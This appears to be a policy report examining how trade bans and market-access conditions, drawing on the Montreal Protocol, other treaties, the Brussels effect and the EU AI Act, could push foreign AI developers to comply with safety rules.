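Barrett describes the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer as unusually favourable, and doesn't claim that trade bans alone protected it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls that experience "remarkably particular". The trade bans probably persuaded countries such as Korea, which depended on exports to the parties, to join, but they were not enough to bring in large countries with growing markets at home. The parties that imposed the bans also included the main producers of ozone-depleting substances, which had substitutes to sell.

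Brack reports that negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-parties. Some mainly wanted to increase membership, while others wanted to stop factories from moving to non-parties and saw the extra members as a side effect. The OECD found very few cases of companies relocating, which suggests the bans achieved the second goal. But relocation would also have been rare if the protocol's Multilateral Fund, rather than the bans, had brought most countries in, because companies would have had few non-parties to move to.

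### What happened after countries joined

The treaty's grace period let some countries join without cutting CFCs at once. Between 1986 and 1994, use of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals found in fire extinguishers) fell by 88 percent in the European Union but rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India. According to Gareau, CFC use eventually fell by almost 95 percent.

The phase-out also created a black market. People still needed CFCs for old refrigerators and air conditioners, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to trade. By 1997 the illegal trade had reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. The parties responded by requiring a licence for every import and export. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system, even though they already restricted trade with non-parties.

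Cheating continued even after every country had joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Investigators traced the emissions to illegal production and use by foam manufacturers in China, and the Chinese government began a nationwide crackdown. The scientists could detect the emissions by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter a factory, but no comparable measurement would reveal that a developer had trained a dangerous model.

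### Chemical weapons, wildlife and waste

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, adjusts its trade rules to the danger of each chemical. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe three lists:

| List | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: high risk, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | Banned since April 2000; for three years before that, allowed with a certificate |
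| Schedule 3: some risk, with large commercial use | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

For a Schedule 3 chemical, the importing government must certify how much it is buying, who will use it and for what, and that nobody will use it for weapons or pass it on to another country. Certain products containing Schedule 2 chemicals, including consumer goods packaged for personal use, are exempt from the ban. AI regulators could copy this system by refusing to trade in the most dangerous models with non-parties and asking for a certificate naming the user of a less dangerous one.

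Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that implements the convention, say these measures have helped prevent proliferation and encourage countries to join. The convention now has 193 parties, but Rautenbach and Kumar don't compare this with what would have happened without the trade rules. They also acknowledge a long-standing problem with the records. The amount one country reports exporting often differs from what the other reports importing, sometimes because a country's laws don't let its authorities collect the necessary data and sometimes because of clerical errors.

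Trade pressure seems to fail when governments stay out of a treaty mainly for security reasons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, for reasons that have more to do with security than with the chemical trade. Syria joined in 2013, when it faced the threat of American air strikes. Governments that see advanced AI as vital to their security might be just as hard to move.

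The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is much easier on non-parties than the Montreal Protocol, which requires them to join or win a vote of the members to escape its trade restrictions. When a CITES party trades in a protected animal or plant with a non-party, it may accept documents from that country's authorities that are comparable to the treaty's own permits. The non-party needs only an authority that can issue credible documents. This puts little pressure on its government to ratify, though it does bring its trade under similar rules. CITES has more than 180 parties, but its leniency makes it a poor test of whether excluding non-parties works.

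*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note written for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, covers both treaties and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The Basel Convention bans trade in such waste with non-parties, but a party can make a separate agreement with a non-party if the agreement protects the environment well enough. The United States never ratified the convention and has used such agreements to keep trading in waste with other countries. If an AI treaty had the same exception, a member that depended on American models could sign a side agreement with the United States, which would then have much less reason to join. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, is more hopeful, arguing that such provisions could broaden American participation in a climate agreement.

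### Ships, airlines and banks

Shipping treaties restrict trade ship by ship rather than country by country. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a party must give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from other parties. When a ship enters port, inspectors can check its equipment and documents and detain it until the owner fixes any serious defect. A ship that meets the standards can trade even if its government hasn't ratified the convention, but an owner who wants to use parties' ports gains little by registering a ship in a non-party country.

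Port inspections are similar to approving single AI models. They would suit the surgical robots our developer exports, since an inspector can examine a robot at the border. They would suit the hosted model less well, because it stays on servers in a country where the inspector has no authority. Port inspections also share a weakness with single-model approval, since the government that registered the ship need not improve its own supervision.

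Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign aviation regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The FAA tests how well a country supervises its airlines rather than whether it has joined the agency, because nearly every country has. If a country fails, its airlines may normally keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. They can get around this limit by hiring aircraft and crew from an airline whose country has passed.

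The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after giving the Mexican regulator technical help. Until then, even the safest Mexican airline could not open a new American route with its own planes. This suggests that a country will repair its regulator when its companies depend on one large market, although it is hard to say how much the restriction would have achieved without the technical help. It also shows that a single country with a big enough market can enforce international standards.

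The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, works without a treaty. It assesses both member and non-member countries and publishes two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix weaknesses while the FATF monitors them. The FATF asks governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the black list, or to take stronger measures. North Korea and Iran have long been on the black list. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which may check payments from a listed country more closely or refuse them. A country gets off the grey list by completing an agreed plan and showing the FATF that the reforms are working.

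In 2022 the FATF reported that the share of countries complying satisfactorily with its recommendations had risen from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent. There is no comparison group of countries that did not face FATF pressure, so the rise may have had other causes. The figure also mainly measures whether governments have passed the right laws and created the right institutions. The FATF's own assessments of how well these work in practice have been much less favourable.

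Experts disagree about whether money laundering fell. Supporters of the system argue that the new laws make criminal money easier to trace and seize, while critics reply that the authorities still recover only a tiny fraction of it. Neither side has a reliable total to compare over time, because criminals hide what they launder. An AI regulator could easily make the mistake of counting the safety laws that countries pass without checking whether developers have become more careful.

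### The wider evidence on treaties

In a 2022 review, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the findings. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm.

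The review also compared transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement mechanisms (such as financial sanctions or expulsion) as ways of holding countries to their promises. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This appears to support an AI treaty with trade penalties over one that relies on reporting, as the Council of Europe's convention does.

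But the evidence on enforcement is limited. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding therefore depends on only two treaties outside trade and finance, and either could have succeeded for other reasons. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier writes that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

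The review's results also don't show how large each treaty's effect was. The original studies measured very different things, from child labour to pollution, so the reviewers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A more precise study therefore gets a higher score even when the effect is the same. If two studies both find a 5 percent improvement, but one has a standard error of 2.5 points and the other of 1 point, their scores are 2 and 5.

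An AI treaty enforced by import bans would still be a safety treaty, so the good record of trade treaties doesn't automatically apply to it. Countries join trade treaties to sell more to one another, and they usually benefit from keeping their promises. Under an AI safety treaty, a member would have to slow its own developers while everyone shared the benefit. The review also examined penalties for countries that break a treaty they have joined, which differ from pressure on countries that never joined.

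### How AI differs from CFCs

AI shares some features that helped the Montreal Protocol. The most dangerous models come from a few producers, and their effects can cross borders. Treaty members with their own AI industries would also gain from keeping out foreign competitors that spend less on safety, which would make the threat of a ban more believable.

The largest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI treaty is who would be outside. The main CFC producers joined the protocol early, so non-parties risked losing access to the leading suppliers as well as the largest markets. If the United States or China refused to join an AI treaty, an import ban would cut the treaty's members off from leading suppliers. The ban would hurt members most in the fields where the excluded models were furthest ahead.

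AI also has no clear equivalent of the CFC substitutes. DuPont could replace one chemical with another that did the same job. A developer can make a model safer with better testing and security, but if the treaty required the developer to delay a model or not build it at all, the developer would have nothing to sell instead. Compliance would be more attractive if safety measures also made models more reliable, because customers would pay for reliability.

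Paying countries to join would be harder too. The ozone fund could calculate what it cost a factory to change its equipment, and the sums were small enough for rich countries to pay. Nobody can put a similar figure on what a government would lose by accepting limits on its most advanced AI, especially if it expects AI to bring military power. Members could offer countries without leading developers access to technology instead of money. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or another body to share safe AI and its benefits widely, which could help persuade those countries to join, as the ozone fund helped persuade India and China.

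Trade pressure would probably work best on countries in Korea's position, where developers earn much of their income in members' markets and the government has no overriding military reason to stay out. The United States and China both have large home markets, and their governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

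## When does a foreign firm comply rather than leave the market?

South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol partly because its electronics companies earned so much in the markets of countries that had already joined. An AI developer outside a treaty would make a similar calculation, and simple algebra shows what the result depends on.

### The basic calculation

Let *P* be the yearly profit a developer earns in member markets before it pays for compliance. Let *C* be the yearly cost of compliance, and *L* the profit the developer loses elsewhere by complying. It gains from complying if

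*P* > *C* + *L*

*P* includes only the profit the developer would give up by leaving. Training a model costs the same whether or not anyone in a member state buys it, so leaving would not save that money. A developer that loses money overall can therefore still have a large *P*. *C* covers testing, security, paperwork and staff. *L* covers the loss of customers in other countries who switch to a rival because the compliant model is more cautious or arrives later. Any punishment from the home government for complying would also add to *L*.

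Suppose the developer of our hosted model has revenue of $10 billion a year. It keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the costs it could avoid by not selling. Complying would cost it $300 million and reduce its profit elsewhere by $200 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of revenue from member markets | Profit there (*P*) | Cost of complying (*C* + *L*) | Result |
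|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $500 million | Leaves, because complying would lose it $300 million |
| 15% | $600 million | $500 million | Complies and gains $100 million |
| 30% | $1,200 million | $500 million | Complies and gains $700 million |

The developer breaks even by complying when member markets supply 12.5 percent of its revenue. A country that supplies 5 percent could not make it comply alone, but six such countries acting together could. At 15 percent, the developer would gain little by complying, and it would leave if the standard cost another $150 million.

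Estimates of the EU's market share and of compliance costs are rough. In a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. They based this on the EU's share of the world economy and on estimates that Europe accounted for about 20 percent of AI spending and 22 percent of the software market. They also cite the European Commission's estimate that its draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. An earlier study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17 percent.

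A 10 percent rise in costs would not drive many profitable AI companies out of the EU. Some investors estimated that the average AI company had a profit margin of 50 to 60 percent. At the lower figure, a company with $100 of sales and $50 of costs would pay $5 more and still keep a margin of 45 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that such a rise could cut the average margin to between 40 and 50 percent, but that is about twice the drop it would cause.

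Small companies are more likely to be driven out, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on sales. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, 30 percent of it from member markets, would earn $60 million in profit there at a 40 percent margin. A testing programme that cost $100 million a year would drive it out, while a company twenty times its size could easily afford the programme.

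### One version or two

A developer that stays has a second choice. It can sell the compliant model everywhere, or make a separate version for member markets and leave the original unchanged elsewhere. Let *D* be the yearly cost of keeping two versions. The developer will pay whichever is smaller, *L* or *D*, so it gains from complying if

*P* > *C* + min(*L*, *D*)

The cost of offering two versions of a product, *D*, depends mainly on how early in development the versions have to separate, a distinction Siegmann and Anderljung call early versus late forking. A rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines requires only a line of text on the screen, which the developer can show in some countries and not others. In 2019 Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data may require the developer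 to train a second model from scratch, which means paying for the computing twice and maintaining both models.

The cost of offering a compliant version worldwide also depends on the requirement. A safer training method costs little more when the model gains another million users, but human oversight requires more staff as the company adds customers. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report. When a rule depends on human labour, companies therefore have a reason to comply only where they must.

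Suppose members consider three conditions for our developer, again with invented costs in millions of dollars a year:

| | Checking users' ages | Screening training data | Capping the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in member markets (*C*) | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Profit lost elsewhere with one version (*L*) | 400 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Cost of keeping two versions (*D*) | 10 | 800 | 800 |
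| Cheaper choice | Two versions | One version | Two versions |
| Total cost | 60 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Share of revenue at which it breaks even | 1.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Almost any developer would accept an age-check requirement, but customers outside member markets would see no difference. A requirement to screen training data would drive out more developers, but those that stayed would sell the screened model to everyone.

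The cap shows why it is hard to control the most dangerous models through market access. With 30 percent of its revenue at stake, the developer would stay and train a weaker model for member markets, but it would keep building the stronger one, which could still be stolen or escape. Members could close this gap by applying the cap to every model the developer trains, wherever it is sold. The developer could then no longer comply by keeping two versions, so compliance would cost $1.8 billion. The developer would leave unless member markets supplied more than 45 percent of its revenue.

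### The Brussels effect

When a company sells one compliant version everywhere, a market's rules affect people far outside it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes most of its rules. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU could spread its standards this way without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. An interview, Bradford's *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

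1. The market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the institutions to write good rules and enforce them.
3. The government is willing to make strict rules. If another market's rules are stricter, companies will follow those instead.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, while investors can send their money to another country.
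5. Companies can't easily split their products or conduct by market.

The fourth condition favours rules that apply to sales in member countries over rules that apply to work done there. If members regulated only training on their territory, a developer could train its models elsewhere, but it can't move its customers.

Bradford's fifth condition, indivisibility, takes three forms. A merger between global companies is legally indivisible, since they can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some products are technically indivisible, as when a company can't separate its European users' data from everyone else's. Others are economically indivisible, because making two versions would lose the savings of large-scale production. Companies may also keep one standard to protect their reputation, so that customers elsewhere don't feel they are treated worse than Europeans.

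The Brussels effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, because a company that already meets the EU standard may lobby its own government to impose it on local rivals. But Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had shown this happening for only one EU rule, a scheme for environmental management.

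Market-access conditionality is different from both forms of the Brussels effect. It governs only what enters the market, and it can work without any Brussels effect. European rules required only that Tesla's European cars comply, and they did. The Brussels effect is a side effect that depends on what companies and governments outside the market choose to do. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* uses the term more loosely. It distinguishes four Brussels effects and counts EU laws that apply directly to companies abroad as the first, but a company that obeys such a law is doing what the law requires, which is not a side effect.

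If developers responded to a market-access condition by selling one safer version worldwide, people in non-party countries would use it too. For an AI treaty, this side effect could matter more than the condition itself, because members want protection from dangerous models wherever people use them.

Older EU rules changed what companies did outside the EU in some industries but not in others. The EU's chemicals regulation changed what companies sold around the world, because the chemicals industry is highly global. Its rules on metals had no such effect, because most metal companies sell within one region. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018, a survey of popular websites found that 58 percent offered Americans the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service, both of which GDPR gives to Europeans.

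### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected companies to follow parts of it worldwide, most likely for medical devices. Makers of these devices usually sell one product globally and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second version. They thought the same could happen with general-purpose models if compliance required changes to training. They did not expect it for credit scoring or most government uses of AI, where suppliers tend to work within one country or region.

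They also described how testing for the EU could indirectly lead a developer to fix a model everywhere. The tests may reveal a fault that exists in every copy. It would then be hard to fix the fault only for Europeans, especially if an American court might later ask why the company had ignored it elsewhere.

They expected some governments to copy parts of the act, especially those that traded heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, though California might. They also warned that companies could launch products elsewhere first and bring them to the EU late or not at all. Alex Engler was more doubtful about the act's influence in a report that year for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He argued, in the words of the report's title, that the act would have global impact but "a Limited Brussels Effect". Brookings summarises his analysis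 in *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*.

### AI products that companies have kept out of the EU

The warning about late launches came true, although the best-known case did not involve the AI Act. In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but said it would not offer the new version on iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest technology platforms treat their competitors. Apple said regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other companies' assistants.

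The EU disputes this, as *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (ABC News, 2026) reported the day after the announcement. In August the Commission published a question-and-answer page with a rather different account from Apple's, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

This was Apple's second such delay. It had held back its first set of AI features from EU iPhones in 2024, also citing the DMA, and released them there in spring 2025. The second time, it gave no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed it with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, but Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*).

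Apple did offer Siri AI to EU customers on its Mac computers and its headset, so it could split the product by device as well as by region. This suggests that *D* was small. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the DMA to have little influence outside the EU for this reason, and suggested that it might do more than the AI Act to affect how large companies deployed AI in Europe.

Apple also kept selling iPhones in the EU. It gave up only whatever extra profit the assistant would have brought in, which was probably small compared with its total European sales. The *P* in the formula is therefore the profit that depends on compliance, and a company with a large business in a market can still lose little by withholding one product. Regulators would have more power over such a company if they made all its sales conditional on compliance, but they would hurt their own consumers far more if it refused.

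A firm can delay a product's release to bargain with regulators. In early October, Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that Siri AI's European release would be delayed by about five months at best, and he saw the delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission (Van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Companies close to the break-even point have the least to lose by holding out. In our invented example, the developer with 15 percent of its revenue in member markets gains only $100 million a year by complying, so waiting five months would cost it about $42 million. If waiting persuaded members to halve the cost of compliance, the developer would save $250 million every year.

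By contrast, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model released in September 2024, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images as well as text. They could still use the text-only versions, as well as products that others had built with the image versions. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to withhold such models. Since downloads earn a developer little, *P* is small and even a modest legal risk can outweigh it. But a licence can't stop the files from crossing a border, so the model could still circulate in the EU without the developer's cooperation.

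No company in these cases left the EU altogether. The cases also give a lopsided picture of how companies respond, because the press reports withheld products but not developers that quietly improve their testing for every market.

### Have other governments copied the AI Act?

The best evidence on imitation comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched laws, official guidance and strategies for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. The jurisdictions they studied have no frontier developer of their own and include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

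Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Most duties fell on the companies that use AI or sell products built with it.

These results probably overstate the EU's influence. The twenty include the EU itself, France and Germany, so only seventeen could have imitated the EU from outside. Schwab and colleagues also recorded what the rules contain but did not trace where they came from, and a government might have taken its ideas from the G7 or the OECD, which have published their own AI principles. However, the mapping stopped at the end of July 2026, when some governments were still writing their laws. Kenya and Nigeria were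 drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, also found that few countries had imitated the EU's AI rules. Peru had two AI laws that resembled the EU's, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

California regulated frontier AI in 2025, as Siegmann and Anderljung had thought possible, but it did not copy the EU. Its law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two laws which found that California's main categories of harm have no direct equivalent in the EU's.

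The GDPR spread faster. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung named six countries with similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. But the GDPR built on a 1995 European privacy law, so other governments had had more than twenty years to become familiar with the approach. The EU also makes it easier to send personal data to countries whose laws protect it well. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the draft AI Act offered no comparable reward, and thought the EU was unlikely to use trade conditions to spread the Act.

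### Is the effect weakening?

Critics of the Brussels effect argue that several of Bradford's conditions no longer hold for AI, including the willingness to make strict rules. In October 2025 the Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* pointed out that the EU seemed to have paused the AI Act's rollout under pressure from industry and its own member states, while adopting a strategy to promote AI. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, adds that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that technology rules could once reach across borders because few politicians paid attention to them, and that this is no longer true.

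The most important criticism for a treaty regulator is that AI companies may be able to split their products by market. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI differs from data protection in this respect. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. *D* is low because the expensive part, the model, is already built.

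Iradukunda (2025), also cited by Schwab and colleagues, replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the developers that sign it. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for frontier models whose developers may have to change the model to reduce its risks. Christoph is probably right about documents and disclosures, but Iradukunda's argument is stronger for changes to training. However, some safety measures that work on a model's answers, such as filters, may be easy to switch off outside the EU.

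Others reply that counting copies of the AI Act is the wrong way to measure its influence. Bradford argues that companies can converge on one standard even while the great powers disagree about the law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the act's influence abroad fits experimentalist governance better than the Brussels effect. In experimentalist governance, governments try their own approaches and revise them as they learn from one another. On that view, California's law could draw on the AI Act without closely resembling it.

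ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American technology think tank, calls market-access conditions coercive and complains that countries adopt EU rules without a democratic say in them or regard for local needs. Bradford maintains that the EU coerces nobody, because market forces are enough to spread its rules, though this distinction matters little to a company that would lose 30 percent of its revenue by refusing to comply.

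It is disputed whether developers would split their safeguards between the EU and other markets, but researchers could partly test this by sending a model the same dangerous requests from inside and outside the EU and comparing the answers. If the model refused equally often in both places, the developer would probably be using one set of safeguards worldwide. Researchers would still need evidence from the company to tell whether EU rules were the reason.

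## How does the EU AI Act reach companies outside the EU?

The EU's AI Act is the fullest working example of a law that sets conditions on market access for AI. Most of its duties fall on providers, wherever they are based. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. This power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

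### What brings a foreign company within the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to companies outside the EU in two main cases. The first is when a company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means being the first to supply it there for distribution or use in the course of business, even if nobody pays. Our developer does so when it sells access to the hosted model to a customer in Lyon, exports a surgical robot to a hospital in Warsaw, or offers the open-weight model for download. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law, list direct downloads among the ways of placing a model on the market. The EU treats offering a file to Europeans as supply within its own market, even if the file was posted abroad, so it doesn't need to prove that the file caused harm in Europe.

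The second trigger is the use of an AI system's output in the EU. Suppose a Spanish bank sends loan applications to a contractor in the developer's home country, and the contractor scores them with AI and emails the scores back. Nobody has supplied an AI system in the EU, but the Act covers the contractor because the bank uses the scores in Spain. Without this trigger, companies could avoid the rules by moving the work abroad. Article 2 refers to any output used in the EU, while the recitals refer to output intended for use there. The recitals' narrower wording would protect a contractor whose client passed the scores to a Spanish bank without telling the contractor.

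The output trigger applies only to AI systems, which are finished applications such as a chatbot or a scoring tool, not to the models inside them. The duties on a general-purpose model begin only when someone places it on the EU market.

A developer can therefore avoid those duties by staying out of the EU market, as Meta tried to do with the image versions of Llama 3.2. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models cover cases where a developer clearly excludes the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The Commission then treats that company as the model's provider. This gives the Commission someone to hold responsible, but the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

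### What the three products would have to meet

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it enters the EU | Customers use it online | People download the weights | An importer brings in the robot |
| Main duties | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | The copyright policy and the summary; the other duties too if the model poses systemic risk | Risk management, human oversight, and an assessment of conformity before sale |
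| Enforcement begins | August 2026, for models released since August 2025 | The same | August 2028 |
| Main enforcer | The Commission | The Commission | National authorities |

The Act adds further duties for models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer must then:

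- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, such as the loss of human control over the model;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The last duty applies even to data centres that EU officials have no right to enter, because the EU can make good physical security there a condition of selling the model in Europe.

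Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Signatories agree to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

The robot falls under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Once the rules apply, the importer will have to check that the developer has completed the assessment before bringing the robot into the EU. Until then, the robot must still meet the EU's older rules on medical devices.

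Providers of hosted models that generate text or images have another duty, which applies to the finished service. Since 2 December 2026, providers of generative systems that were already on the EU market before August have had to mark the systems' output as AI-generated in machine-readable form. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect the same day. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

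### A representative inside the EU

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-weight models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

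The representative gives regulators a person to contact within their own territory but does not guarantee that the developer will comply. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on models fall on the provider, so a developer with no assets in the EU might still avoid paying. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative. Mätzler's company sells representative services, so it has a commercial interest in developers taking the duty seriously.

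### Copyright rules for training abroad

The copyright duty is the clearest example of how a condition of sale can regulate conduct in another country. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

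Suppose a developer outside the EU copies a French newspaper's archive onto servers in its home country, where the law allows this even if the newspaper objects. French copyright law would not normally cover copying done entirely abroad. But under recital 106 of the AI Act, the duty to have a copyright policy applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place, so that no developer can gain an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards. The developer may still train on the archive and sell the model at home, but to sell the model in the EU, it needs a policy that would have kept the archive out of the training data.

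Removing a newspaper's influence from a finished model may mean training it again, so the developer has to decide whether to respect European copyright reservations before training starts, perhaps before it knows where it will sell the model. A second version for Europe would also be expensive, which makes the duty to respect these reservations one of the most likely to produce a Brussels effect.

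The duty's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles, but they cannot create duties that the articles lack. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and a developer could argue that this law does not apply to copying abroad. The Commission could reply that the duty regulates the model sold in Europe rather than the copying. That reply fits the article's purpose better, but EU judges would decide the question.

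### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission can escalate through four powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

1. **Information (Article 91):** it can request documents and answers from the developer.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92):** it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand the access they need.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93):** it can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
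4. **Fines (Article 101):** it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. It can fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe. It would usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requiring corrective measures. The developer can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

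The fixed sum of 15 million euros matters for companies with turnover below 500 million euros, since 3 percent of their turnover would be less. For larger companies, the maximum fine is 3 percent of total turnover, regardless of how much they sell in the EU. Our developer, with revenue of $10 billion, could be fined up to $300 million. If it made 5 percent of its sales in the EU, at the profit margin assumed earlier, it would earn $200 million a year there before compliance costs, so a maximum fine would equal 18 months of that profit. The risk of such a fine deters developers from selling in the EU and ignoring the rules, but it also gives those with few European customers another reason to leave the EU market.

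Withdrawal would work well against the hosted model and the robots, but it could not recover downloaded copies of the open-weight model.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. According to Mätzler, the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets of questions.

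One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers and had not sent the request to everyone.

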